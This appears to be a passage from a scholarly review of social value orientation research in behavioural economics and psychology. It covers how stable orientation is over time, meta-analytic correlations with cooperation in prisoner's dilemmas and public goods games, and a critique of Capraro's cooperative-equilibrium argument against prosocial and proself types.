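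A German panel of 2,583 people gives weaker evidence of stability. Of those who were altruistic or averse to inequality at the start, 84.5 per cent were in one of those two groups again two years later. But the two groups made up 76 per cent of the whole sample at the start. If their sizes stayed the same, about 76 per cent would have been in them again even if people's first and second results were unrelated.

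### Average drift and drop-out

Frei and colleagues' correlations compare people's ranks, so they do not reflect a change that everyone shares. If every participant's angle fell by 10 degrees, the correlation would still be 1, even though many people would move from prosocial to individualist. Events can shift a whole population. In *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*, Castillo and Hernandez (2025) followed 1,262 farming households from 2019 to 2022, through the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a lasting decline in trust and in how generous people thought others were.

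In Frei and colleagues' panel, angles fell by only about 0.6 degrees a year, perhaps because participants became familiar with the task. Older participants nevertheless had higher angles than younger ones, by about 1 degree per decade of age. Since individuals did not become more prosocial during the study, this difference may be between generations, although four years is a short time in which to observe ageing.

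In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) found a far larger drift. They tested the same 35 German students three times, four weeks apart, and hid each person's choices from the experimenters. In four of the games, students could take up to 500 cents from another person. They took 302 cents on average in the first wave, 425 in the second and 496 in the third. By then almost everyone took the full amount, so there were hardly any differences between students for an orientation to predict.

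The students also moved second in two prisoner's dilemmas, stating how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. For each of these four decisions, between 54 and 63 per cent defected in all three waves, and at most 9 per cent cooperated in all three. Another 20 to 29 per cent began by cooperating and ended by defecting. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that students were generous at first because they thought the experimenter expected it, or that having been generous once made them feel entitled to be selfish later. Either explanation would mean that a first measurement overstates how prosocial people are. But the sample was small, and Frei and colleagues found no comparable decline among hundreds of people over four years. Brosig-Koch and colleagues also cite a study with the same multi-wave design in which average cooperation in a one-shot public goods game was quite stable.

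Drop-out creates a different problem, because researchers can measure stability only among people who return. Frei and colleagues found no sign that people with low or high angles were more likely to leave. This suggests that drop-out did not distort the average score, but the people who left could still have been those whose orientations changed most. The paper's tables show that younger people were more likely to drop out in later waves, although its text states the opposite. Participants in the last wave had an average age of 38.8, compared with 33.4 for those who missed it. Older participants' scores also changed less between waves, so the four-year correlation probably slightly overstates how stable orientation was in the original group.

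### Orientation as a temporary state

Some researchers hold the older view that orientation is partly a state, which circumstances can induce, as well as a lasting trait. As Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) recount in *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Messick and McClintock ignored individual differences in their 1968 experiment and tried to induce motives by calling the other player a "partner" or an "opponent" and by displaying the scores in different ways. In his 1972 theory of social motives, McClintock introduced individual differences only in the last of six propositions.

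Pulford and colleagues revived this approach with the Centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Passing doubles the total money, but if the other player stops next, the player who passed earns less than they would have by stopping. The game ends when someone stops or after eight decisions, and stopping later means more cooperation. Participants played 20 games, each with a randomly chosen anonymous partner.

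The researchers induced orientations by adding one sentence to the instructions, either a competitive reminder that the players' decisions would determine "who wins" or a cooperative one about how many points both players would earn. Among 60 students, games ended on average at decision 5.85 with the cooperative reminder, 5.35 with the competitive one and 4.90 with none. Students with no reminder cooperated least, which is odd if the competitive reminder made people more competitive.

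A second experiment, with 114 people, added an individualistic reminder, about the money players would receive for themselves. Players given this reminder cooperated longest, to decision 6.72, compared with 6.30 for the cooperative reminder, 6.32 for no reminder and 5.98 for the competitive reminder. Only the difference between the individualistic and competitive groups was statistically significant, so the experiment did not clearly replicate the effect of the cooperative reminder. The individualistic group's result also shows why the Centipede game is a poor test of motives. A selfish player who expects the other to pass can earn more by passing too and stopping later.

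After the second experiment, participants completed the Triple Dominance Measure. Cooperative scores were a better predictor of how long people cooperated than the reminders were, and the reminders had no detectable effect on the scores. This favours the trait view, though people who had just played 20 games may have answered in line with how they had played. Pulford and colleagues also acknowledge that the reminders may have changed what players expected of each other. In that case, a sentence in the instructions could alter cooperation without changing orientation.

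Even if instructions change people's motives for an hour, this is compatible with the stability Frei and colleagues found, because a reminder could make everyone more cooperative and still leave the same people at the top of the ranking. There would be more reason to doubt lasting orientations if small changes in the situation reordered people. Greiff and colleagues came closer to showing this when they compared four arrangements of the Slider and found that most people's angles varied by more than 5 degrees. However, some of that variation is the measurement error that appears whenever people repeat the task.

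## Correlational studies: how well orientation predicts a single choice

Much of a person's orientation lasts for years, but that doesn't mean it is a good predictor of whether they will cooperate. To test this, researchers usually have people complete an allocation task and then play a social dilemma, and correlate their scores on the task with their choices in the dilemma.

### One experiment with 100 people

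Murphy and colleagues ran such a test with 100 people who had not taken part in their comparison of instruments. Each person completed the Slider Measure and then played one anonymous prisoner's dilemma. A lottery determined who was paid for their decisions, so any decision could cost them money. The correlation between SVO angle and cooperation was 0.239.

If half of the participants cooperated, the cooperators' average angle would be about half a standard deviation above the defectors'. In a random pair of one cooperator and one defector, the cooperator would have the higher angle about 64 per cent of the time.

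A sample of 100 people is too small to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.42. At the lower end, orientation would be almost useless for predicting cooperation, while at the upper end it would account for about 17 per cent of the variation.

The order of the tasks may matter too. People who have just made several decisions about sharing with a stranger may still have sharing in mind when the game begins, or may want to act consistently. Either would make the correlation higher than if the game took place a month later.

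### What the pooled studies found

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 82 studies. The overall correlation between orientation and cooperation was 0.30. It was 0.29 in give-some games, in which players contribute to a common good, and 0.22 in take-some games, in which they draw on a shared resource. Both figures are below the overall average, so the correlation was probably higher in studies of other games, such as the standard prisoner's dilemma.

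Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, carried out a much larger search, covering 51 personality traits and six games. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the analysis. They asked 385 researchers for correlations missing from the researchers' papers, and about half supplied them. For social value orientation, they had 248 independent samples with 42,779 people. Orientation's average correlation with prosocial behaviour across the six games was 0.26, the highest for any of the traits. They corrected for error in the trait measures where they could, but this did not change the average for orientation.

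Three of the six games were social dilemmas. Thielmann and colleagues list separate results for each in the paper's *Supplemental Materials*. In the commons dilemma, people share a resource that they can exhaust, as in Liebrand's 1984 experiment.

| Game | Samples | People | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 92 | 16,007 | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.48 |
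| Public goods game | 66 | 10,497 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.49 |
| Commons dilemma | 29 | 3,919 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| All social dilemmas | 182 | 29,303 | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 |

For the prisoner's dilemma, the average correlation is known quite precisely, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.35. But a new experiment would have its own payoffs, instructions and participants, and its true correlation would probably fall within a wider range, the prediction interval, which runs from 0.17 to 0.48. Payoffs seem to explain some of this spread, since orientation predicted cooperation better in games with a sharper conflict of interest.

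The interval for the public goods game almost reaches zero, so orientation may hardly matter in some versions of the game. The interval for the commons dilemma is narrow because the results varied no more than they would by chance.

In both meta-analyses, orientation predicted contributions to a common good better than it predicted restraint in using a shared resource. The two are not independent, however, because Balliet worked on both and the 2020 team searched the earlier paper's references for studies to include.

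Neither average is specific to one-shot games. Across all traits, 57 per cent of the dilemma studies that Thielmann and colleagues collected used one-shot games, and 32 per cent used repeated games with feedback, with a median of 18 rounds. They did not test whether repetition changed the correlation between orientation and cooperation. Balliet and colleagues tested this and expected a larger correlation in one-shot games, but did not find one.

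Their expectation was reasonable, because selfish players have a reason to cooperate when a partner can retaliate, which should narrow the gap between proselfs and prosocials in repeated games. But a repeated game also yields many choices from each person, and their average contains less error than a single choice. These effects may have cancelled out. If so, the pooled averages are a fair guide to one-shot games, although a direct estimate would be better.

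The choice of instrument made little difference to the correlation. Across all six games, the average correlation was 0.25 for the Triple Dominance Measure, 0.26 for the Ring Measure, 0.28 for the Slider Measure and 0.34 for older sets of decomposed games. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The Slider's finer scores may help researchers predict behaviour, but the gain so far looks small.

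### Missing studies

If researchers publish strong correlations and leave weak ones unpublished, the published average will be too high. Thielmann and colleagues therefore compared published and unpublished results. For orientation, the average correlation was 0.26 in both the published results (31,570 people) and the unpublished ones (12,281 people).

The same comparison showed a gap for some other traits. For honesty-humility, a questionnaire trait describing people who avoid exploiting others, the average correlation was 0.22 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. The comparison can evidently detect a bias of this size, which makes the absence of a gap for orientation more convincing.

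Thielmann and colleagues also used trim-and-fill to check for missing studies. Results from small studies vary widely, but they should scatter evenly above and below the average. If there are fewer low results than high ones, some low results are probably missing. Trim-and-fill estimates how many are missing and recalculates the average to correct the imbalance. It detected no missing studies of orientation in social dilemmas, so the average stayed at 0.28. In the dictator game, it detected 18 missing studies and reduced the correlation from 0.32 to 0.21. That correction is uncertain, because two other tests for a similar imbalance found nothing significant in the dictator game.

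These checks are limited because only about 27 per cent of the orientation samples were unpublished, compared with more than half of all results in the 2020 data set, and because the team could not get usable data for 177 relevant documents. Even so, an average of 0.26 among more than 12,000 people in unpublished samples is hard to reconcile with a large publication bias.

### Does real money weaken the link?

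Balliet and colleagues found that orientation and cooperation correlated at 0.39 when participants were unpaid and 0.23 when they were paid. Orientation therefore explained about 15 per cent of the variation in cooperation without payment and about 5 per cent with it. The correlation of 0.23 is close to the 0.239 that Murphy and colleagues found, also in a game with real money.

Thielmann and colleagues found that social value orientation predicted choices about equally well whether payoffs were hypothetical or real. The average correlation across the six games was 0.25 with hypothetical payoffs (53 samples) and 0.26 with real ones (170 samples). After they adjusted for the type of game, group size and whether the game was repeated, the estimated effect of real payoffs on the correlation was zero, with a standard error of 0.02.

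The correlation could plausibly be stronger or weaker when the money is imaginary. Generosity then costs nothing, so people who like to appear generous can do so in both the allocation task and the game, which would strengthen the correlation. But if selfish people appear generous mainly in the game, the gap in cooperation between them and prosocial people would shrink, which would weaken it.

The two meta-analyses may disagree partly because they compared different games. Balliet and colleagues studied only social dilemmas, whereas the 2020 comparison included games in which orientation had little or no relation to behaviour, so payment had little or no correlation to weaken. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nearly two-thirds of the results for orientation came from social dilemmas. If payment lowered the correlation by 0.16 in dilemmas and had no effect in other games,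 the difference across all games would still be about 0.10, or five times the standard error. This calculation assumes that paid and unpaid studies were similarly spread across the games, which may not be true.

The definition of payment may also differ. In about 6 per cent of the games in the full 2020 data set, researchers led participants to expect money that depended on their choices but did not pay it. Thielmann and colleagues left these games out of the comparison. An analysis that counted them as paid or unpaid could reach a different result.

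Paid and unpaid studies can also differ in their participants, instructions or payoffs, and in a set of 82 studies, such differences could produce a gap that payment did not cause. The 2020 analysis used about three times as many results and adjusted for some of these differences, so it deserves more weight as a test of payment in general.

It is still unclear whether payment affects the correlation in dilemmas in particular. About three-quarters of the samples for orientation involved real payoffs. If the same was true of the dilemmas, the 2009 figures would imply an average of about 0.27, very close to the 0.28 that Thielmann and colleagues found. The overall average for dilemmas is therefore compatible with either a large effect of payment or none. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to play the same dilemma for money or for imaginary points. Until then, a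 cautious estimate of the correlation in a paid prisoner's dilemma is between 0.23 and 0.32.

### Does one money-splitting task merely predict another?

In both an allocation task and a prisoner's dilemma, people make choices about money for themselves and a stranger. Thielmann and colleagues raise the concern that the correlation between the two tasks may reveal little about personality because the tasks are nearly the same. They warn that this similarity probably explains some of orientation's lead over other traits.

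The average correlation between orientation and behaviour was 0.32 in both the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. If similarity were the main reason for the correlation, it should be strongest in the dictator game, because dividing a sum with a passive recipient is essentially an allocation task. People's choices in that game are also steadier over time than in the prisoner's dilemma, which should make them easier to predict. When Thielmann and colleagues compared games in a single statistical model, the estimate was somewhat higher for the dictator game (0.36) than for social dilemmas (0.28). But if the trim-and-fill correction for missing studies is accurate, the correlation is lower in the dictator game than in dilemmas.

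The ultimatum game provides another check. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The second player therefore chooses between two splits, as in an allocation task, but the correlation between orientation and acceptance was −0.03 across 25 samples. A similar format is not enough to produce a correlation. This evidence is weakened, however, because prosocial motives conflict in this game. Accepting an unequal offer gives the other player more money, while rejecting it leaves both players equal.

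Questionnaires avoid the problem of a shared format because they do not ask people to split money. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation had an average correlation of 0.20 with honesty-humility and 0.19 with questionnaires about concern for others. Because a shared format cannot explain these correlations, people who cooperate do differ in their wider attitudes to others. If the questionnaires captured the relevant motives as well as allocation tasks do, the remaining gap of about 0.12 between the two measures' correlations with cooperation would come from the format.

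Personality measures probably capture the motives behind cooperation less well than allocation tasks do. Agreeableness is a broad trait that includes trust, politeness and sympathy, and it correlated at only 0.05 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Frei and colleagues' panel, agreeableness was steadier over two years than orientation, so instability cannot explain its weak correlation. It seems to include too much that is irrelevant to the choice. An allocation task measures how much of their own money people will give up for a stranger, which is narrower and more relevant.

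If the aim is only to predict choices in a dilemma, it doesn't matter that the best predictor resembles the dilemma. The theory behind SVO implies that both tasks should reflect the same weight w. The resemblance is a stronger objection to the claim that orientation explains cooperation in ordinary life, where people rarely divide a fixed sum with a stranger. Some evidence does extend beyond money. In Liu and colleagues' data, for example, the Slider angle helped predict whether people left a stranger a choice between different items.

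### What a correlation of 0.3 means for people and pairs

Suppose again that half the players are prosocial and half of all players cooperate. With a correlation of 0.30, guessing that every prosocial will cooperate and every proself will defect would be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The pooled estimates translate as follows, under the same assumptions:

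| Estimate | Correlation | Variation explained | Prosocials who cooperate | Proselfs who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, paid | 0.23 | 5% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| 2009, all studies | 0.30 | 9% | 65% | 35% |
| 2020, prisoner's dilemma | 0.32 | 10% | 66% | 34% |
| 2009, unpaid | 0.39 | 15% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

These figures are respectable for psychology. Thielmann and colleagues put the typical correlation in research on personality and social behaviour at about 0.20. But even on the highest estimate, three in ten prosocials defect, so a person's type is a poor basis for confidently predicting their choice.

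Knowing a person's type is even less useful for predicting their choice when cooperation is rare. Suppose that only 30 per cent of people cooperate and the correlation is still 0.30. About 44 per cent of prosocials and 16 per cent of proselfs now cooperate. Prosocials are still more likely to cooperate, but most people of both types defect, so the best guess about anyone, whatever their type, is that they will defect. That guess is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing that prosocials will cooperate and proselfs will defect would be right only about 64 per cent of the time.

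Differences between types have larger consequences when people meet in pairs. If each prosocial has a 65 per cent chance of cooperating, two prosocials who choose independently will both cooperate 42 per cent of the time. Two proselfs will both cooperate only 12 per cent of the time. In Capraro's game, with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, the prosocials would earn an average of 11.5 cents each and the proselfs 8.5. A correlation that predicts one person's choice poorly can therefore still matter to an organisation that brings many people together.

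### How high could the correlation go?

A correlation of 0.3 looks weak beside a maximum of 1, but 1 is out of reach when people do not always make the same choice in the same game. Frei and colleagues' retests allow a rough estimate of the realistic maximum. Suppose that every score and every choice reflects a stable tendency plus some unrelated error. Then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the choice)

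A test-retest correlation estimates a measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that is stable. Over two years, the retest correlation was 0.64 for the Slider and 0.33 for a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma. If the true correlation, meaning the one between the stable tendencies behind the two measures, were 1, the observed correlation would be √(0.64 × 0.33), or about 0.46.

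Most of the loss in correlation comes from the game. Even a perfect measure of each person's tendency to cooperate would correlate at only √0.33, or 0.57, with a single choice.

On this estimate, the average correlation of 0.32 for the prisoner's dilemma is about 70 per cent of the maximum possible. Orientation explains 10 per cent of the variation in cooperation, out of a maximum of about 21 per cent.

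The ceiling of 0.46 is rough because a two-year retest correlation counts real change as error. If some people become more prosocial between 2015 and 2017, the correlation can fall even though their new orientation still predicts how they play in 2017. When the allocation task and the game take place in the same session, the ceiling depends on same-day reliabilities, which are probably higher.

The Slider's one-week retest correlation in Frei and colleagues' panel was 0.79. Thielmann and colleagues cite retest correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 for choices in games, far above the 0.33 that Frei and colleagues found. With 0.79 for the Slider and 0.70 for the game, the ceiling on their correlation would be 0.74, and a correlation of 0.32 would be less than half that ceiling. Most of the retests that Chuang and Schechter reviewed gave lower figures for games, so the appropriate ceiling is probably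 between 0.46 and 0.74.

Errors that affect both tasks can also distort the estimate. Someone who misunderstands the payoffs, or wants to impress the experimenter that day, may do so in both the allocation task and the game. This would raise the correlation within a session even if orientation had no lasting link to cooperation, and could push it above the calculated ceiling.

Researchers could measure the lasting link more clearly by collecting more than one choice from each person. Thielmann and colleagues point out that correlations should be larger when people make several one-shot choices. If each person played six prisoner's dilemmas on separate occasions, each with a new stranger, the expected correlation between orientation and average rate of cooperation would rise from 0.32 to about 0.48. This estimate uses the two-year reliability of 0.33 for each choice.

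## The argument that payoff-sensitive cooperation rules out types

The correlation of about 0.3 between orientation and cooperation is an average over games with very different payoffs. Capraro argues that the effect of those payoffs is a reason to give up on proself and prosocial types. His argument has four steps:

1. People cooperate in one-shot dilemmas even when nobody can reward or punish them afterwards.
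2. The rate of cooperation in the same kind of game changes with the payoffs.
3. The same person may therefore act more or less cooperatively depending on the payoffs.
4. It is therefore very hard, or impossible, to divide people into proself and prosocial types in a way that predicts what they will do.

Capraro states the conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the main text he calls a predictive division "extremely difficult, if not even impossible". In the abstract he writes that the payoff effect "makes impossible" such a division and "proves" that people are cooperative by nature. His longer working paper, *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation* (2013), says more mildly that people "cannot be merely divided" into the two types. Most SVO researchers could accept this milder statement, since they don't claim that orientation is all that matters,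 but the abstract's version would make their typology useless for prediction.

Step 1 doesn't count against types, so the case against them rests on steps 2 to 4. Capraro lists three older explanations of cooperation: types, external control such as sanctions, and long-term strategies in repeated games. Cooperation between anonymous strangers who meet once is a problem only for the last two. It also doesn't prove that cooperation is natural, because people could have learned it.

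### Capraro's alternative

Capraro's own model, the cooperative equilibrium, has no types in it. He assumes that players forecast how the game would go if everyone pursued their own interest and how it would go if everyone acted as a group, and that they then act on the more optimistic forecast. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, which we can call the 20-cent game. The calculation goes as follows:

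- If both players pursue their own interest, both defect and each gets 5 cents. The selfish forecast is 5 cents.
- If both act as a group, each gets 15 cents, but either might break away. A player who breaks away gains 5 cents if the other still cooperates (20 instead of 15) and loses 10 cents if the other defects too (5 instead of 15). Capraro turns this temptation and this risk into a probability of breaking away, 5 / (5 + 10), or 1/3.
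- Someone who cooperates therefore expects 15 cents with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3. The group forecast is 10 cents.

Because 10 is more than 5, the players treat 10 cents as the least that each of them should get, and they cooperate just often enough to reach it. If both cooperate with probability λ, each can expect

15λ² + 20λ(1 − λ) + 5(1 − λ)² = 5 + 10λ

cents, which equals 10 when λ is 1/2. The model thus predicts a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. The observed rates were 58 and 65 per cent, and Capraro puts the excess in the higher one down to the way the experimenters presented the game.

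He also applies the model to a game with T = 10, R = 7, P = 3 and S = 0. The temptation is 3 and the risk is 4, so the probability of breaking away is 3/7 and the group forecast is 7 × 4/7, or 4. Players who both cooperate with probability λ expect 3 + 4λ, which equals 4 when λ is 1/4, so the predicted rate is 25 per cent. The data come from *The online laboratory* (Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser, 2011), in which 30 people at Harvard University played for these amounts in dollars and 155 workers on Mechanical Turk played for a tenth as much. The cooperation rate was 37 per cent in the laboratory and 47 per cent online. Among the 74 online workers who correctly answered all five questions about the payoffs, it was 39 per cent.

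The model correctly predicts that people cooperate less in this ten-dollar game than in the 20-cent game, but its predictions are too low for every sample. The laboratory group had only 30 people, so its result is compatible with a true rate of 25 per cent, but the online results are not.

Capraro's model does better with the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers each claim between 180 and 300 for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the one who claimed less also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty of the same size. With a bonus of 5, the model predicts claims of 296 or 297, and about 80 per cent of players claimed at least 290. With a bonus of 180, it predicts that everyone will claim 180, and about 80 per cent did. Few personality researchers would expect orientation to produce a change that large, and the model predicts it from the payoffs alone, with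 no parameters fitted to the data.

A predicted cooperation rate of one half could mean that every player has an even chance of cooperating, or that half the players always cooperate in this game and the other half always defect. Capraro claims to predict only the average behaviour of a population. He writes that nobody should expect to predict an individual's behaviour from the payoffs alone, and he hopes that later versions of the model will include factors such as age, culture and family history. Orientation could be one of them. It correlates with cooperation, which it would not do if every player had the same chance of cooperating. A model could predict every average correctly without explaining these differences between people.

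### How fixed weights produce payoff effects

Suppose instead that each person puts a fixed weight w on a stranger's payoff. If cooperating costs c and gives b (5 and 15 cents in the 20-cent game), it is worth wb − c to the person who does it, so they cooperate if

w > c/b

The threshold weight is c/b, which is 5/15 (about 0.33) in the 20-cent game and 3/7 (about 0.43) in the ten-dollar game. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 38 cents will cooperate in the 20-cent game and defect in the ten-dollar game, although they care about strangers equally in both.

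The table applies the rule to five invented people in four games.

| Person | Weight w | b/c = 10 (threshold 0.10) | b/c = 3 (threshold 0.33) | b/c = 2.33 (threshold 0.43) | b/c = 1.25 (threshold 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Ben | 0.20 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Clara | 0.38 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
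| David | 0.60 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Eva | 0.90 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Cooperation rate** | | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The cooperation rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent as the benefit-to-cost ratio falls, even though nobody changes the weight they put on the other player's payoff. Economists explain in the same way why more people buy a concert ticket at 20 euros than at 60. Each person has a maximum they will pay, and more people have a maximum of at least 20 euros than of at least 60.

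This simple form of the rule holds only if the cost and benefit of cooperating are the same whether the other player cooperates or defects. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the threshold also depends on what a player expects the other to do.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derived equivalent thresholds for a range of games. They calculated how much of the group's total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff so that nobody gains by abandoning the best joint outcome. For the two-person prisoner's dilemma the share is c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the 20-cent game. With half the total added, a player values each of their own cents at 1.5 and each of the other player's at 0.5, a ratio of 1/3, as before. Apt and Schäfer remark that Capraro's conclusions about how payoffs affect cooperation agree with theirs, although he used a different method. The direction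 of the payoff effects therefore doesn't support his model over one with fixed weights.

The public goods game has a similar threshold. When a player puts one more unit into the pool, they lose that unit and get α back, so it costs them 1 − α. Each of the other N − 1 players gains α. A player who gives each of the others the same weight w will contribute if

w > (1 − α) / ((N − 1)α)

With four players and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, just as in the 20-cent game. If the experimenter raises α to 0.75, the threshold falls to 1/9, and everyone with a weight between 1/9 and 1/3 starts to contribute. Adding players also lowers the threshold. With 40 players and α = 0.5, it is 1/39, because each unit in the pool benefits 39 other people. This holds only if people care about each member of a crowd as much as they would about a single partner, which may well be false.

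### From averages to persons

If a type is a fixed behaviour, prosocials cooperate in every dilemma and proselfs in none. Average cooperation would then be the same whatever the payoffs, and step 2 of Capraro's argument would refute the theory. If a type is instead a range of fixed weights, average cooperation should change with the payoffs, so the theory predicts step 2.

Capraro's evidence does count against the typology in its most idealised form. Because c/b always lies between 0 and 1, pure individualists never cooperate in these games and people who maximise the joint payoff always do. A population of only these two types would not react to the benefit-to-cost ratio, but real populations do. So either many people have weights between those of the two types, or something besides weights, such as expectations, also affects whether people cooperate.

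In step 3, Capraro draws a conclusion about individuals from group averages. Different people played the 20-cent and ten-dollar games, so nobody observed a single person changing their behaviour. Suppose that the online groups were comparable and that the same people would have cooperated at rates of 58 per cent in one game and 47 per cent in the other. At least 11 per cent of them must then have behaved differently in the two games, but the averages are compatible with any figure up to 95 per cent, which would mean that nearly everyone who cooperated in one game defected in the other. Fixed weights imply the lowest figure, with all the changes in the same direction.

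So it is reasonable to conclude that some people would act differently in the two games. But step 4 requires their behaviour to be unpredictable, and that doesn't follow. Three of the five people in the table cooperate in some games and defect in others, yet if we know the payoffs, we can predict all 20 choices from the five people's weights.

A population with fixed weights could even reproduce Capraro's predictions exactly. His general formula for the prisoner's dilemma, rewritten in terms of the benefit-to-cost ratio, gives a cooperation rate of

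(b/c − 2) / (b/c − 1)

when b/c is above 2, and zero otherwise. Now imagine a population in which the share of people with a weight of w or less is w/(1 − w), for weights from 0 to 1/2. Half of these people have weights of 1/3 or less and three-quarters have weights of 3/7 or less, so 50 per cent cooperate in the 20-cent game and 25 per cent in the ten-dollar game. The match holds at every other ratio as well. This population is artificial, since nobody in it has a weight above 1/2. But it means that average cooperation rates in such games, however many of them researchers collect, could never show that people lack fixed weights.

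Capraro himself later explained payoff effects with fixed differences between people. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, suppose that players think others may see through them. A player's type consists of two beliefs: how likely the partner is to cooperate, and how likely the partner is to notice a switch to defection and defect in return. Cooperating is rational if the product of these probabilities is at least c/b. If a player puts them at 70 and 50 per cent, the product is 0.35, which is enough for the 20-cent game but not for the ten-dollar game. This is the same threshold rule, with the product of two beliefs replacing w. To explain why average cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost, Capraro and Halpern assume that the population contains a wide spread of types.

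They also concede that an older model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin predicts every regularity on their list. In that model, people can differ in how much weight they put on their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worst off. The cooperative equilibrium fails to predict one of the regularities, which concerns price competition between firms.

Another possible explanation is that everyone is selfish but some people cooperate by mistake. In the prisoner's dilemmas discussed here, this mistake costs the player c, so it should become more common as c falls. But Capraro and Halpern point out that the standard model of such mistakes never yields more cooperation than defection, because players still choose the better-paying option more often. The model therefore can't explain cooperation rates of 58 and 65 per cent. Under it, b would also have no effect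 on cooperation, since the benefit goes to the other player.

We cannot tell from payoff effects alone whether cooperators care about their partners or worry that a partner would detect their plan to defect and defect too. Allocation tasks help separate these motives because the recipient cannot defect in return. *Benevolent Characteristics Promote Cooperative Behaviour among Humans* (2014), with Capraro as lead author, had some Mechanical Turk workers decide how much a stranger would receive, at no cost to themselves, before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In two groups with different maximum amounts, the people who went on to cooperate had been more generous on average, although the relation was only borderline significant in one group. This is a small version of the standard SVO experiment, with the same kind of result.

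### What a label can predict without the payoffs

Capraro is right that "prosocial" and "proself" do not predict behaviour by themselves. To see how much depends on the payoffs, suppose that people's weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the Slider Measure classifies everyone with a weight above 0.41 as prosocial. If everyone follows the threshold rule without error, they behave as follows:

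| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Threshold weight | Prosocials who cooperate | Proselfs who cooperate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 100% | 76% | 24 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 100% | 19% | 81 |
| 2.33 | 0.43 | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 34% | 0% | 34 |

Most proselfs cooperate when cooperating costs them little and benefits others a lot, and most prosocials defect when it costs them almost as much as it gives others. Predicting whether a prosocial person will cooperate therefore requires knowing the payoffs.

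The two types differ most in how often they cooperate when the threshold for cooperating is close to the cutoff that separates them. The difference should therefore be largest at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2.4, and it may be small at a ratio of 10 even if people's weights are perfectly stable. This could partly explain why correlations between orientation and cooperation vary so much from study to study.

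Real behaviour is much less orderly than the table. In the game with a ratio of 3, the invented population would show a correlation of about 0.85 between type and cooperation, far above the average of 0.32 in actual prisoner's dilemmas. Measurement error and inconsistent choices explain part of the shortfall. Another part probably arises because players respond to things other than the payoffs and their own weight.

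Capraro also objects that models with free parameters, like these, are "not predictive, but descriptive", because researchers have to fit them to the behaviour they are meant to explain. This criticism would be fair if researchers inferred the weights from cooperation rates, but they can measure the weights beforehand with an allocation task. About 59 per cent of the people Murphy and colleagues tested were prosocial, and the instruments' cutoffs lie close to the thresholds in Capraro's two games. We should therefore expect roughly that share to cooperate in the 20-cent game and somewhat fewer in the ten-dollar game. The observed rates were 58 to 65 per cent and 37 to 47 per cent respectively, and Capraro's predictions of 50 and 25 per cent are no closer. This is only a rough check, because the share of prosocials ranges from under half to about 70 per cent across samples, and different people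 did the allocation tasks and played the games.

### What would count against fixed weights

A theory that allows cooperation to vary with the payoffs must still rule out some results. Fixed weights imply that cooperation should not change if the threshold stays the same. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested games in which this prediction can fail.

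They ran two public goods games and two prisoner's dilemmas on Mechanical Turk, with 62 to 78 people in each. In the public goods games, α was 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemmas, a cooperator paid 10 cents to give the other players 30 cents, split equally among them. The thresholds below follow from the rule for fixed weights.

| Game | Threshold weight | Cooperation predicted by Capraro's model | Cooperation observed |
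|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 players | 0.33 | 0% | 39% |
| Public goods, 40 players | 0.03 | 35% | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | 0.33 | 50% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 11 players | 0.33 | 0% | 26% |

For the public goods games, the last two columns give the average contribution as a share of the endowment.

Fixed weights fit the results of three of the four games. The small public goods game and the two-person prisoner's dilemma have the same threshold, and people cooperated about equally in both. They contributed much more in the large public goods game, where the threshold is far lower. But cooperation was 16 percentage points lower in the 11-player prisoner's dilemma than in the two-player version, even though the threshold is the same because the total benefit is still 30 cents. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), so it needs replicating. If it is real,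 a single weight that applies equally to every stranger is too simple. People might care less about each person when a benefit is divided among many, which would fit all four results. Barcelo and Capraro instead suggest an aversion to unequal outcomes, and show that the full Charness–Rabin model fits the direction of both group-size effects. So does Capraro's own model, but they describe its numerical predictions as "still quite off".

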